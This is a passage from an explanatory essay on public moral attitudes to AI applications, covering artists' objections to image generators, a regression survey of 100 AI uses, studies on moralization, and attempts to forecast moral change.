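Most of these artists could apparently accept AI art generators on some terms. The 27% who want no money but object to anyone else profiting resemble people who would donate a kidney but oppose a market in kidneys. Some of the 10% who rejected every option may be unwilling to accept generated art on any terms, but others may have wanted terms that weren't offered.

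Companies already sell image generators that are supposed to answer the objection about consent. *Dream machine* (2026) lists several, including Firefly, which Adobe trained on licensed and public-domain images and for which it pays contributors. Few professionals seem persuaded. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, only a handful had chosen to use an image generator in their work, and one illustrator had stopped using Adobe's software altogether for fear that a client's pictures would be used for training. That fear is still about consent, so artists' reluctance to use licensed products doesn't prove that they object to the lack of a human maker.

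Most opponents of AI art in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* called their opposition absolute, which suggests that licences and royalties would not satisfy them. But people who have only heard of generators trained on scraped pictures may struggle to imagine any other kind, just as many opponents of GM food could not imagine a safe version.

### An auction, a film studio and an actress

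In early 2025, more than 6,000 artists signed a letter asking Christie's to cancel a New York auction of AI art, saying that many of the works came from models trained on copyrighted pictures without permission. Christie's replied that the works showed "human agency in the age of AI". The auction went ahead and raised more than $700,000, beating the estimates.

That March, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, and within days users had redrawn their family photos and favourite memes in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese studio known for hand-drawn films. Critics shared an old clip of its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki calling computer-generated animation he had been shown "an insult to life itself". He said this in 2016 about a writhing, zombie-like figure that reminded him of a disabled friend, so we can't infer from the clip what he thinks of the Ghibli-style images. OpenAI said its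 generator would block imitations of individual living artists but allow the styles of whole studios. In October a Japanese trade group that represents Ghibli and other companies asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission.

In September 2025, Eline Van der Velden said that talent agents were interested in representing Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" she had created. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA responded with all three objections. It said that the program had learned from actors without permission or pay, that such characters would put actors out of work, and that this one had "no life experience to draw from, no emotion". Van der Velden answered that Tilly was a work of art and not a replacement for a human being. The union also reminded producers that its contracts required them to notify it and bargain before using a synthetic performer. It could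 enforce those contracts, but it had no comparable way to enforce its view that acting requires life experience.

Opponents have achieved more where they, or people who fear offending them, decide what gets published or sold. The publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 over concerns that it was written partly with AI. Artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues report that most conventions ban AI work from the areas where artists sell to fans, and that art directors will blacklist illustrators who use AI.

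### Why would people moralize a picture?

People treat generated art as a moral matter, even though looking at a generated landscape hurts nobody, because they connect it to rules they already hold, such as those against stealing, cheating in a contest, and passing off someone else's work as your own. Feinberg and Kovacheff called this kind of connection "moral piggybacking" in their study of people's views on meat.

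The rule against cheating depends partly on effort. In 2022 Jason Allen won a blue ribbon for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made in Midjourney, and people on Twitter were outraged when they found out. *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art*, in Nautilus, reports that Allen had tried 624 prompts. That is a lot of work, but many painters would not count it as the right kind. Zhang and colleagues tested the role of effort by inventing "SuperPainter", an AI that supposedly took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. Students rated its pictures as more creative and beautiful than those of an ordinary AI, but they didn't like them any better, and they still preferred pictures labeled as human-made.

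People also seem to want something from art that they don't want from other products. When Zhang and colleagues asked students to rate ideas for using new materials, the label made no reliable difference. A good use for resin is good no matter who thought of it, whereas a painting is also a message from someone. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which people who believed that AI had made a work felt less awe, and then less empathy for its subjects. One of the Chinese painters said her name used to guarantee that a picture was original, and now it might not.

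Group membership then makes it harder to stay undecided, because condemning AI is also a way for artists to show that they belong. One of the painters had friends who insisted that "real artists must reject AI completely" and others who posted AI drafts every day. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), artists face pressure to use AI to survive commercially and to avoid it to protect their reputation. False accusations of using AI are especially hard on newcomers without a recognisable style and on Black and other nonwhite authors. Some artists now record themselves at work to prove they didn't use it.

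In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 99% of the artists disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. The researchers recruited largely through their own social networks and warn that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to respond. The survey measured dislike, so it doesn't show how many of these artists would ban the technology.

The Chinese interviews show how such views can change over time. In 2021 many of the painters treated AI as a toy. In 2022, when generated pictures spread across their forums, they called it soulless and worried about theft. By 2024 several used it for backgrounds, references and rough sketches, though they still cared who owned the result and did certain parts themselves. One let AI suggest colours and layouts but would not let it touch a character's face, because "the face is where everything lives". She won't give up that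 limit for convenience, but she doesn't oppose the technology absolutely.

### Is the quarrel really about money?

A sceptic would say that artists are defending their incomes and using moral language because it wins more sympathy, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Among the Chinese painters, those who worked for studios and clients took up AI sooner, often despite their misgivings, because deadlines left them little choice. By 2025 some were earning less for more work, and pay became a main complaint. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the threat of job cuts also greatly increased bias, even though the students had no illustration jobs to lose.

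But that last detail also counts against the sceptic, because people with nothing at stake took the artists' side. Bara's participants were not protecting their own incomes either. Among the Chinese painters, the hobbyists stayed sceptical of AI longer than the professionals, though they had no clients to lose. One hobbyist always draws the sketch and the final details by hand, because otherwise the drawing doesn't feel like hers. A complaint about money can also be a sincere moral complaint, as when a waiter is angry that his employer wronged him by keeping his tips.

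Photography and recorded music raised the same objections, and their history suggests which ones money can settle. In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography a refuge for failed painters and a mortal enemy of art. Three years later, after a French court ruled that photographs could count as art under copyright law, the painter Ingres and others signed a protest. Portrait miniaturists lost most of their trade, and some of them took up cameras. The claim that photographs had no author weakened as photographers showed how much they chose and arranged. In 1884 the United States Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him and designed the scene. Allen made a similar case for his 624 prompts, but in 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register his picture because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney generated.

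Musicians' fight against recorded music was mainly over pay. The composer John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that "mechanical music" would ruin the nation's taste, and complained that record companies paid composers nothing. Congress gave composers a royalty of two cents a copy in 1909. When sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930, their union ran advertisements in which a robot played to the audience. In 1942 the union stopped its members from making records until the companies agreed to pay into a fund for live performances. Hardly anyone now thinks it is wrong to play a record, although the cinema jobs never came back.

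On this evidence, royalties could settle much of the dispute over consent and pay, and people may get used to the job losses, as they did when cinema orchestras lost their work. The precedents are less useful for the objection that generated art has no human maker. Sousa's opponents could answer that a record preserved a real singer's voice, and photographers could point to the person behind the camera, but someone who sells a song made from a one-line prompt can't give either answer.

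## Can an application's features predict whether people will accept it?

AI companions, simulations of the dead and generated art all reached the public before researchers knew much about how people would react to them. Companies and governments could predict such reactions if people judged every new use of AI by the same few features. Eriksson and colleagues designed their survey, the source of the earlier ratings of AI romance, to test this idea. They proposed five features: how risky, beneficial, dishonest and unnatural a use seems, and whether it reduces accountability by making it unclear who answers for the outcome.

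They chose the five after a pilot survey in which 120 Americans judged 88 uses of AI on 12 possible moral considerations. They kept the considerations that best predicted acceptance. For the main survey they listed 100 uses. Forty are things people might do with AI in private life, such as asking it for spiritual guidance. Another forty are things organisations might do with it, such as letting it sentence criminals. The other twenty are ways of treating an AI system, such as insulting it.

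The 589 participants matched the American population on sex, age and political affiliation. Each judged 12 randomly chosen uses. The researchers averaged the answers for each use, so a use's "risk" is the share of people who ticked "It is risky".

People rated letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons as the least acceptable use, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant as the most acceptable, at 6.01. The nuclear use scored poorly on several qualities, with 94% of people calling it risky, 62% unnatural and only 8% beneficial, but it did not have the most extreme score on any single quality.

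### From ticked boxes to a rating

The researchers used multiple regression, a method that finds the set of weights that brings the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones. For the 40 personal uses, it gives the equation behind the earlier comparison of AI romance with crisis support:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

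Each quality is measured as the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. If nobody ticked any qualities for a use, it would score 3.90, just below the midpoint of 4. The table shows the calculation for two uses, emotional support in a personal crisis and a romantic relationship with a robot.

| | Weight | Crisis support: share | Crisis support: effect | Robot romance: share | Robot romance: effect |
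|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 3.90 | | 3.90 |
| Risk | −1.04 | 0.37 | −0.38 | 0.42 | −0.44 |
| Benefit | +2.72 | 0.62 | +1.69 | 0.11 | +0.30 |
| Dishonesty | −1.16 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Unnaturalness | −1.59 | 0.58 | −0.92 | 0.97 | −1.54 |
| Reduced accountability | −0.11 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Rating from the equation | | | 4.21 | | 1.91 |
| Actual rating | | | 4.25 | | 1.89 |

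(The effects for crisis support add up to 4.22 because of rounding.)

The equation also closely predicts the rating for a use similar to a grief bot, creating an AI version of yourself to interact with others after your death. It predicts 2.32, and the actual rating was 2.42. This rating seems low compared with Iwasaki's experiment, in which 58% of people accepted a simulation of Catherine once they knew she had agreed, since people who make their own simulation have also consented. The difference may be that Catherine had grieving friends who wanted to talk to her, while only 20% of participants in this survey thought that a simulation of oneself would benefit anyone.

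The researchers fitted the weights to the same 40 uses, so these figures are not forecasts and were bound to come fairly close to the actual ratings. On average, the equation is off by about 0.2 points. Its largest error is for asking AI for relationship advice and following it without consulting a human, where it gives 2.67 and the actual rating was 3.52. Perhaps participants thought that adults are free to take foolish advice. The equation overestimates the rating for sex with a robot, giving 2.40 when the actual rating was 1.99, so something besides the five qualities may count against that use.

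The weights are quite different for organisations. Reduced accountability hardly matters in the personal equation, but it can take almost a full point off an organisational use. Unnaturalness and dishonesty also weigh more (−2.62 and −2.27), and benefit weighs less (+1.05). But the organisational equation, which starts from 5.92, gives 4.16 for crisis support and 2.10 for robot romance, close to the results in the table, so the different weights don't show that people apply stricter moral standards to organisations. Different weights can give similar totals because the qualities overlap, with a correlation of −0.62 between unnaturalness and benefit across the 100 uses. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the individual weights.

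In the 20 items about treating AI systems, people strongly rejected feeding an AI false data to make it biased (1.50) and forcing one to work beyond its safety limits (1.61), but they accepted shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24). In the 2026 journal version, Eriksson and colleagues argue that these judgments are consistent because people are judging what the humans do. Deception and coercion seem wrong in themselves, while switching off a machine seems a legitimate use of control. A simpler explanation for the two lowest ratings may be that a biased or overloaded AI could hurt people. 93% of participants called it risky to push an AI beyond its safety limits.

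### Leaving one use out

An equation nearly always fits the data it came from better than it fits new data, because some of the weights will reflect chance. Leave-one-out prediction is a way to check for this. The researchers set aside one of the 100 uses, fitted an equation to the other 99, and used it to predict the rating of the missing one. They then put that use back and set aside the next, until they had 100 predictions, each from an equation fitted without the use in question. The usual score for such a test is:

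R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between each rating and the average rating)

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, about 3.6, and a score of 1 means they are all exactly right. The five qualities scored 0.914, so they explained 91.4% of the variance. The researchers had committed in advance to explaining at least 50%.

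The figure fell to 69.6% when the equation included only risk and benefit. The other three qualities help with cases such as using AI to make a dating profile more attractive. Few people call this use risky and almost half see a benefit, but it scores only 3.23, presumably because most people call it dishonest.

This is an impressive result, but the test was easier than predicting the reaction to something new. Many of the uses closely resemble another use on the list. When the researchers set aside the launch of nuclear weapons, the data still included the launch of conventional weapons, which scored 1.34. When they set aside sex with a robot, the data still included romance with a robot. A harder test would set aside a whole category, such as everything to do with relationships, and predict it from the rest. Leaving out one use at a time also doesn't correct for how the researchers chose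 the five qualities. They picked them because they worked well in the pilot, and about two-thirds of the final uses came from the pilot's list.

The equation also can't predict acceptance without the ticks. To get them, a company would have to ask people whether its product seems risky or unnatural, and it could just as easily ask them whether the product is acceptable. The equation would be useful for forecasting if product designers or outside experts could guess the ticks correctly before anyone ran a survey.

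### Do the qualities come before the verdict?

Participants ticked the qualities and gave their verdicts in the same sitting, so their dislike of a use may have influenced what they ticked. If that happened often, the ticked qualities would reflect the verdicts they were supposed to predict.

To deal with this, they ran a more conservative test. For each use, they split people into those who found it acceptable and those who didn't, worked out how often each group ticked each quality, and averaged the two rates with equal weight. Suppose 60 people reject a robot nanny and 10 accept it, and 90% of the opponents but only 40% of the supporters call it risky. The ordinary risk score is 83%, mainly because there are so many opponents. The balanced score is 65% whatever the size of each group, so a use can't look riskier than another merely because more people dislike it.

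The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variance, about half of the original 91.4%. This probably understates how much the qualities shape people's verdicts. If people oppose a robot nanny because they think it is risky, giving supporters and opponents equal weight removes part of a real effect. The scores must also be unreliable for the least popular uses. Hardly anyone accepts an AI that launches missiles, for example, so a few people's answers make up half of its average. But 91.4% is probably an overestimate, and we can't determine from this survey where the true value lies between the two figures.

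Supporters and opponents also agreed much more about which uses were risky or unnatural than about which did any good. Across the uses, the correlation between the two camps' ticks was 0.69 for risk, 0.66 for reduced accountability, 0.59 for dishonesty and 0.55 for unnaturalness, but only 0.20 for benefit. Benefit has the largest weight in the personal equation, and some of that weight probably comes from people seeing benefits in whatever they already approve of.

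People in the survey who had used a particular application usually found it more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses. They also saw more benefit and less risk in it. Cause and effect are again hard to separate, because using an application may make people more accepting of it, but people who object to it are also less likely to try it.

### Are risk and benefit enough?

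An earlier study got an even better fit from only two qualities, risk and usefulness. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) showed 1,100 Germans statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as carry out medical diagnoses or be misused by criminals. Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements for risk, usefulness, and whether the development was positive or negative overall. Average risk and usefulness explained about 96% of the differences between the statements' overall ratings, with usefulness counting somewhat more. Whether people expected the development to happen made no reliable difference.

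This seems to contradict the American survey, in which risk and benefit explained only 69.6%. The results probably differ because the two surveys asked for different judgments. Calling something positive or negative is close to adding up its good and bad points, while calling it unacceptable judges what someone has chosen to do. Many of the German statements, such as that AI learns faster than humans, don't describe anyone's choice, so they give people nothing to judge as dishonest.

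The German respondents also had no way to express a moral objection except through the ratings they were given. Someone who thinks that image generators steal from artists could only rate generated art as risky, useless or negative. The statement that AI creates valuable works of art that people trade for money was rated the second safest of the 71 and the second most useless. A reader would conclude from these ratings that Germans find AI art harmless but pointless, and couldn't tell that some people consider it theft.

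Brauner and colleagues also asked whether each development would harm society, but they dropped that question because the answers had a correlation of 0.93 with those about personal risk. People surely know the difference between a danger to themselves and a danger to society, so they may be answering several questions with the same general impression. That would also help to explain the 96%.

Ratings in the two surveys can also depend heavily on how an application is described. AI as a conversation partner in elderly care was the second most positively rated development in the German survey. Americans gave only 2.82 out of 7 to relying on a robot to care for an elderly parent, including company and personal hygiene. Differences between the countries may explain some of this, but the German statement describes giving an elderly person someone to talk to, while the American one suggests that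 a son or daughter has handed the parent's care over to a machine. Both could describe the same product, so a forecast for "AI in elderly care" would be of little use unless it specified what the AI does and what people still do.

### What would change people's minds?

In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked people what would change their verdict on an AI application. Each of the 197 American participants considered five uses, either AI that does a job, such as a lawyer's, or AI that helps with personal health. They said whether each use should be developed and why, then completed a sentence that began with the opposite view. For example, someone who had rejected an AI teacher had to state a condition under which it should be developed.

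Support ranged from 93% for an AI that plans people's nutrition to 38% for an AI elementary school teacher, with 83% for an AI that does IT support and 52% for an AI lawyer. The researchers used a language model to sort people's reasons into those that weighed costs and benefits and those that appealed to a rule. More than 90% of the answers about nutrition and IT support weighed costs and benefits. People appealed to rules most often for the AI teacher, in 30% of answers, and those who appealed to a rule were more likely to reject the use. One participant wrote that "having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral".

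When participants named a condition for changing their minds, 53% of their answers concerned how well the system works. How people would use it came up in 40%, such as letting an AI read applications for government benefits but not decide on them. Effects on society, such as lawyers losing their jobs, came up in 36%, and some answers fit more than one category. Nora would name a condition about performance, and Iris one about use or society. The AI teacher was an exception among the ten uses because the most common condition for accepting it was that it benefit society, which better performance alone would not satisfy.

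Only 7% of the answers fitted none of these headings, including those from people like Tom who said they would not change their minds. That share is far below the 71% of opponents who took an absolute position in the American survey on GM food. The two studies covered different technologies, but the form of the question probably matters more. The GM survey offered people an absolute statement to agree with, while Mun and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence that assumed a condition existed. Someone who wanted to answer "never" had to ignore the instructions. The true share of people who would never accept these uses may well be higher than 7%, and the GM figure was probably too high.

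The percentages also depend on the model that sorted the answers. An earlier version of the paper, by Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, used a different language model to sort the same answers. Conditions about use came to 32% instead of 40%, conditions about society came to 42% instead of 36%, and hardly anyone was classed as unwilling to change their mind. The figure for performance stayed at 53%, so we can be more confident that many people would reconsider if a system worked better or worse than they expected.

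### An unacceptable use may not be a moral issue

Eriksson and colleagues call their five qualities moral, but they asked participants only how acceptable each use was. Two uses can get the same low rating for different reasons, as with robot surgery and robot romance. Flying passengers without a human pilot on board scored 1.94, about the same as robot romance. The equations suggest that if nobody saw any risk in either, the rating for pilotless planes would rise by about 1.5 points and the rating for robot romance by only 0.4, so the resistance to pilotless planes looks largely performance-based.

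An average can also hide disagreement. The AI lawyer in the study by Mun and colleagues averaged almost exactly neutral, but the question allowed only yes or no, so about half the participants wanted it and half didn't. They were also fairly confident in their answers, averaging 3.9 out of 5. A use that everyone finds slightly distasteful is less likely to cause a political fight than one that splits people like this. The average repugnance scores for occupations could hide similar splits.

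Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured moral conviction more directly, in their research on six uses of large-scale data collection. One was a small plane that photographs a whole city every second so that the police can look back at a crime scene. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much their position on each technology was connected to their core moral beliefs, and how much to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in these ratings came from each of several sources.

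| Source of the differences | 376 Americans | 621 Americans | 589 people of 50 nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 34% | 29% | 24% |
| Between technologies | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Pairings of person and technology | 41% | 50% | 56% |
| Remainder | 19% | 11% | 18% |

The figures of about 29%, 6% and 49% given earlier are averages across the three samples. The share due to differences between people resembles the single factor in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers asked two similar questions about each application, which let them distinguish a person's real reaction to a particular application from a careless answer. For example, someone with an unusually strong moral view of banking software would give high answers to both questions.

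In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, by contrast, 36.7% of the variation in individual verdicts lay between applications, about six times as much. The two results are compatible, mainly because the surveys measured different things. The questions about moral conviction don't measure which side a person is on. A man who thinks the police plane saves children's lives and a woman who thinks it destroys their freedom can both answer 7, but if asked how acceptable the plane is, he might answer 7 and she might answer 1. Two technologies can therefore differ greatly in acceptability even if people moralize them equally.

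The American list of 100 uses was also much more varied than the six data technologies, ranging from nuclear war to saying thank you. The estimates by Kodapanakkal and colleagues are imprecise because they cover only six technologies. In the larger American sample, the true share between technologies could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

The variety of the list is probably only part of the explanation. Six of the 100 uses roughly match the six data technologies, and their acceptability still ranges from 2.73 for hiring without human review to 5.60 for detecting financial fraud, a spread of almost three points. In between are monitoring breaches of social norms (3.42), predicting crimes (4.00), watching public places (4.35) and tracking one's health (4.94). Average moral relevance, also on a seven-point scale, never differed by more than 1.7 points between the data technologies in any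 of the three samples. The matches are loose, but the comparison suggests that people agree more about which uses are acceptable than about which ones are moral issues.

Even for acceptability, the equation explains 91.4% of the variation in averages over about 70 people, and averaging cancels out most individual differences. If only 36.7% of the variation in individual verdicts lies between applications, the equation explains about a third of the total variation in those verdicts. The rest depends on who is answering, or on chance.

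The gap between predicting averages and predicting individuals is even wider for moral conviction. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also asked people how risky and beneficial each technology seemed, what emotions it aroused, and whether their positions had to do with concerns such as fairness, liberty or purity. In the larger American sample, these answers explained around 90% of the variation between technologies, though that is less impressive with only six technologies. They explained just 18% of the variation in how particular people responded to particular technologies, which was five times as large. In the international sample, the figures were 52% and 6%. A forecaster who knew exactly how people perceived a new product could probably predict how it would rank against others, but would have much more trouble predicting which of its opponents would come to see it as a matter of right and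 wrong.

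## Can anyone forecast how moral attitudes to a technology will change?

A single survey doesn't show whether moral opposition to a technology is rising or falling. If 30% of people call each of two AI products immoral today, but five years ago the figure was 10% for the first and 60% for the second, a forecaster would expect opposition to keep rising for the first and keep falling for the second. In 1969 a majority of Americans opposed in vitro fertilisation, and anyone who had predicted that this majority would last would have been wrong within a decade.

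Repeated surveys can show a trend, but trends can reverse, and a new use of AI has no past surveys. A forecaster therefore needs to know what changes people's moral views. The most likely causes are the arguments they hear, their own experience, shocking events, and campaigns by organisations they trust.

### Moral and practical arguments

The best experimental evidence is about how arguments affect attitudes. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 4,756 Americans. The first was about police surveillance technology, and the other two were about algorithms that help companies hire.

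A control group read a neutral description of the technology. Other participants read the same description followed by arguments against it. Some arguments were moral, for example that the technology was harmful and biased or that it violated people's freedom. The practical arguments were that it was expensive and inefficient. The table shows how far each group differed from the control group, in standard deviations.

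| Experiment | Support after moral message | Support after practical message | Moral conviction after moral message | Moral conviction after practical message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | −0.44 (harm), −0.42 (liberty) | −0.43 | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (liberty) | −0.10 |
| Hiring, first | −0.44 | −0.46 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| Hiring, second | −0.78 | −0.67 | +0.55 | −0.20 |

Both kinds of message turned people against the technology by about the same amount. But the moral messages strengthened moral conviction, while the practical ones weakened it, though this decrease (−0.10) could be due to chance. In the last experiment, people who read the practical message moved towards Nora's kind of dislike. They became more certain and more extreme in their position, but less likely to see it as a matter of right and wrong.

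The last experiment also tested willingness to compromise. Participants played a game with real payoffs in which they had to agree on a policy with someone who held the opposite view. Those who had read the moral message conceded less than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They were also keener on a mayoral candidate who shared their view and refused to negotiate. Although the practical message weakened moral conviction, it did not measurably increase concessions compared with the control group.

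These effects are small, and Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured them immediately after people read a single message and didn't ask about absolute opposition. Still, the experiments suggest that a forecaster should consider opponents' arguments as well as their numbers. A campaign that calls hiring algorithms a waste of money might win as many supporters as one that calls them discriminatory, but the second campaign's supporters would probably be harder to bargain with.

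### Do people stop objecting once they use it?

Eriksson and colleagues found a link between using an AI application and accepting it. Using the application could make people more accepting, or people who object to it could be avoiding it. If use makes people more accepting, opposition should fade as AI spreads.

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can help separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask people whether AI companions are wrong before any of them had tried one, then ask again a year later. Giving a random half of them a free subscription would be better still, because the two halves would be alike in every other way. Nobody seems to have published a large study of this kind on moral views of AI.

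The closest evidence comes from Meng and colleagues' yearly interviews with Chinese painters, several of whom softened towards AI. But many were under pressure to work faster and the software was improving, so experience may not be why they changed their minds.

Even a randomised trial would miss part of the effect, because people also learn from what happens to others. Most people who now accept in vitro fertilisation have never used it, but many know a family that has.

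### Shocks and comparisons

A shocking event can change opinion faster than experience does. A forecaster can't predict the date of such an event but can estimate how often they happen. Suppose that, once every two years on average, a death blamed on an AI companion makes national news. If the cases occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 39% in the next year and 78% in the next three. The forecaster must then guess how the public will react, which is harder, as the different reactions to Fukushima in Britain and Germany show.

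Technologies can also change morals without much dispute. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, criticise a theory that technology causes controversy by upsetting people's moral routines. They point out that routines can change quietly and an invention can unsettle people before anyone has used it. They think disputes become heated when people are unsure which of their existing values apply. One of their cases is brain death. Once ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, doctors and families no longer knew whether to apply the rules for the living or the rules for the dead.

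Comparisons with familiar things can settle this kind of uncertainty. People who think of a grief bot as a talking photograph will see little wrong with it, while those who think of it as a puppet made from a corpse will be appalled. Some artists compare image generators to thieves, and some companies compare them to art students learning from pictures. A forecaster can list the comparisons people are making, but has no tested way to tell which one will catch on.

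### The pope and other advocates

Organisations such as churches and unions spread these comparisons, and the Catholic Church has been especially active. In January 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026) that faces and voices "reveal a person's own unrepeatable identity". In the same message, he called them "sacred" (ACI Africa, *Pope Leo XIV*, 2026) and criticised people who treat AI as an omniscient "friend" (USCCB, *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*, 2026).

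Although this sounds like the language of sacred values, Pope Leo XIV wrote that the task was "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it". In May he published *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, about AI. It presents humanity with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city, but describes AI in one heading as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance". The theologian Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, describes the pope's judgments as measured. On AI in general, then, the pope is closer to Iris, who accepts trade-offs, than to Tom, who does not.

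Catholics may not adopt even this moderate position. In 1968 Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Church's ban on artificial contraception in an encyclical, and most American Catholics kept using contraception. Others may go further than Leo. For example, a campaigner who wants to outlaw cloned voices can now quote him on the sacredness of the human voice.

Unions and artists' groups have smaller audiences but more direct power, through contracts and bans at conventions. The uses they will fight are fairly easy to predict, because these groups defend their members' work. AI companions don't threaten any organised profession in the same way, so opposition has come mainly from parents, children's charities and religious groups.

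### Reconstructing 150 years of moral change

Historical records might show how these causes affect moral attitudes over decades. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistMoral, a system that estimates how strongly people associated more than 20,000 concepts with morality over the past 150 years.

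The researchers started with a modern experiment in which people saw a word and wrote down the first words that came to mind. The moral relevance of a word is the share of these responses that are moral terms. If people gave 100 responses to "smoking" and 30 were moral terms such as "bad", its moral relevance would be 0.30. A second score, moral polarity, measures whether the moral responses are mostly positive or negative.

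Nobody ran this experiment in 1880, so the researchers had to estimate how people would have answered. They trained a neural network on texts from the 2000s to predict each word's modern score from how writers used it and which words appeared next to it. They then gave the network texts from earlier decades, back to the 1850s.

To test the system, they held back a fifth of the words during training. For these words, the network's estimates of moral relevance had a correlation of about 0.67 with the human scores, so the estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in those scores. This is a good result, but because the human scores date from 2011 to 2018, it only shows that the network can estimate modern associations from roughly contemporary text. It is little evidence of whether the network's estimates for 1880 are accurate.

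For earlier periods, the researchers could only check whether the results were plausible. Countries and peoples had higher moral relevance in decades when they were at war, and the moral relevance of "axis" rose sharply in the 1940s. The concepts whose moral relevance rose fastest were mostly connected with major political events and movements, which fits the idea that shocks and campaigns moralize things. Words that gained moral relevance also became more common in speeches in Congress, though politicians may have led or followed the change.

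Moral relevance is also different from moral conviction. Names of diseases score very high for moral relevance, but hardly anyone thinks catching measles is wrong. If "chatbot" began to score highly, people might be condemning chatbots or only associating them with harm.

HistMoral can't forecast moral change because it needs texts from the period it estimates. To score AI companions in 2035, it would need texts written in 2035. A forecaster could extend a past trend, but the system doesn't show what caused the trend or when it will stop. Ramezani and colleagues call their method "moral inference backward in time" and leave forecasting to future work.

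### How good are the experts?

The largest test of whether social scientists can predict social change gave discouraging results. Igor Grossmann and his colleagues reported it in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023). Teams of social scientists received past data on measures such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States, then forecast each month's values for a year. Eighty-six teams entered the first round and 120 the second.

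On average, the forecasting teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as extending past trends in a straight line, or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simple models and relied on past data. None of the forecasts was about whether people would moralize a technology, but there is little reason to expect forecasting this to be easier.

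In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) had some success forecasting moral opinions. They used a theory that an opinion spreads if people can justify it with arguments that nearly everyone accepts. Liberals and conservatives both care about harm, fairness and liberty, but appeals to purity, loyalty and authority mainly persuade conservatives. The side with more of the widely accepted arguments should therefore gain support over time.

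The researchers measure this advantage by asking people which arguments support each side of an issue. The table shows a simplified version of this measure for a ban on AI companions, with invented figures.

| Argument | Say it supports a ban | Say it supports allowing them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 60% | 15% | +45 |
| Fairness | 20% | 15% | +5 |
| Liberty | 5% | 70% | −65 |
| Average | | | −5 |

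The two sides are nearly even, so the theory would predict only a slight shift towards allowing AI companions. Arguments that AI companions are unnatural would not affect this prediction, however many people made them.

The researchers published their predictions for 102 moral opinions before the next results of a major American survey, which covered 60 of them. The predictions were right about the direction of change for 68% of those 60, whereas extending past trends was right for 60%. But their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for predicting no change. The pandemic also forced the survey to move from face-to-face interviews to the internet, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%, so some of the apparent changes in opinion may not have been real.

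The worst errors were on questions related to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. On free speech for people who want the military to run the country, the predictions were off by about 13 points, a larger error than predicting no change would have produced. Without the 14 questions related to these events, the predictions got the direction of change right 76% of the time. But the researchers chose which questions to leave out after seeing the results, and a forecaster can't know in advance which shocks to ignore.

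The theory also fits changes elsewhere. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) compared arguments with changes in opinion on 33 issues across 94 societies. Opinions with more support from arguments about harm, fairness and liberty tended to gain popularity (correlation 0.63), while those with more support from arguments about purity, loyalty and authority tended to lose it (−0.65). Equal rights for immigrants was a clear exception, losing popularity despite having the stronger arguments. The researchers measured the arguments after these changes had happened, so the study tested the explanation rather than forecasting change.

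If the theory holds for AI, complaints that AI romance is unnatural should slowly lose force, while complaints that image generators treat artists unfairly should last longer. But the theory assumes that the arguments stay the same, and arguments about AI are still changing. For example, the fairness argument would weaken if companies paid every artist. The theory also predicts only which side people will take, and they can change sides without becoming more or less morally convinced.

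Experts can also predict a backlash that does not happen. *Can large language models help predict results* reports that 119 researchers forecast the results of a large set of experiments on how people react to expressions of anger. Their forecasts correlated strongly (0.87) with the actual results, but they expected people to punish women for being angry, and this did not reliably happen. The predicted backlash was against people rather than a technology, but forecasters who study moral outrage could easily make the same mistake about AI.

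### What a proper test would look like

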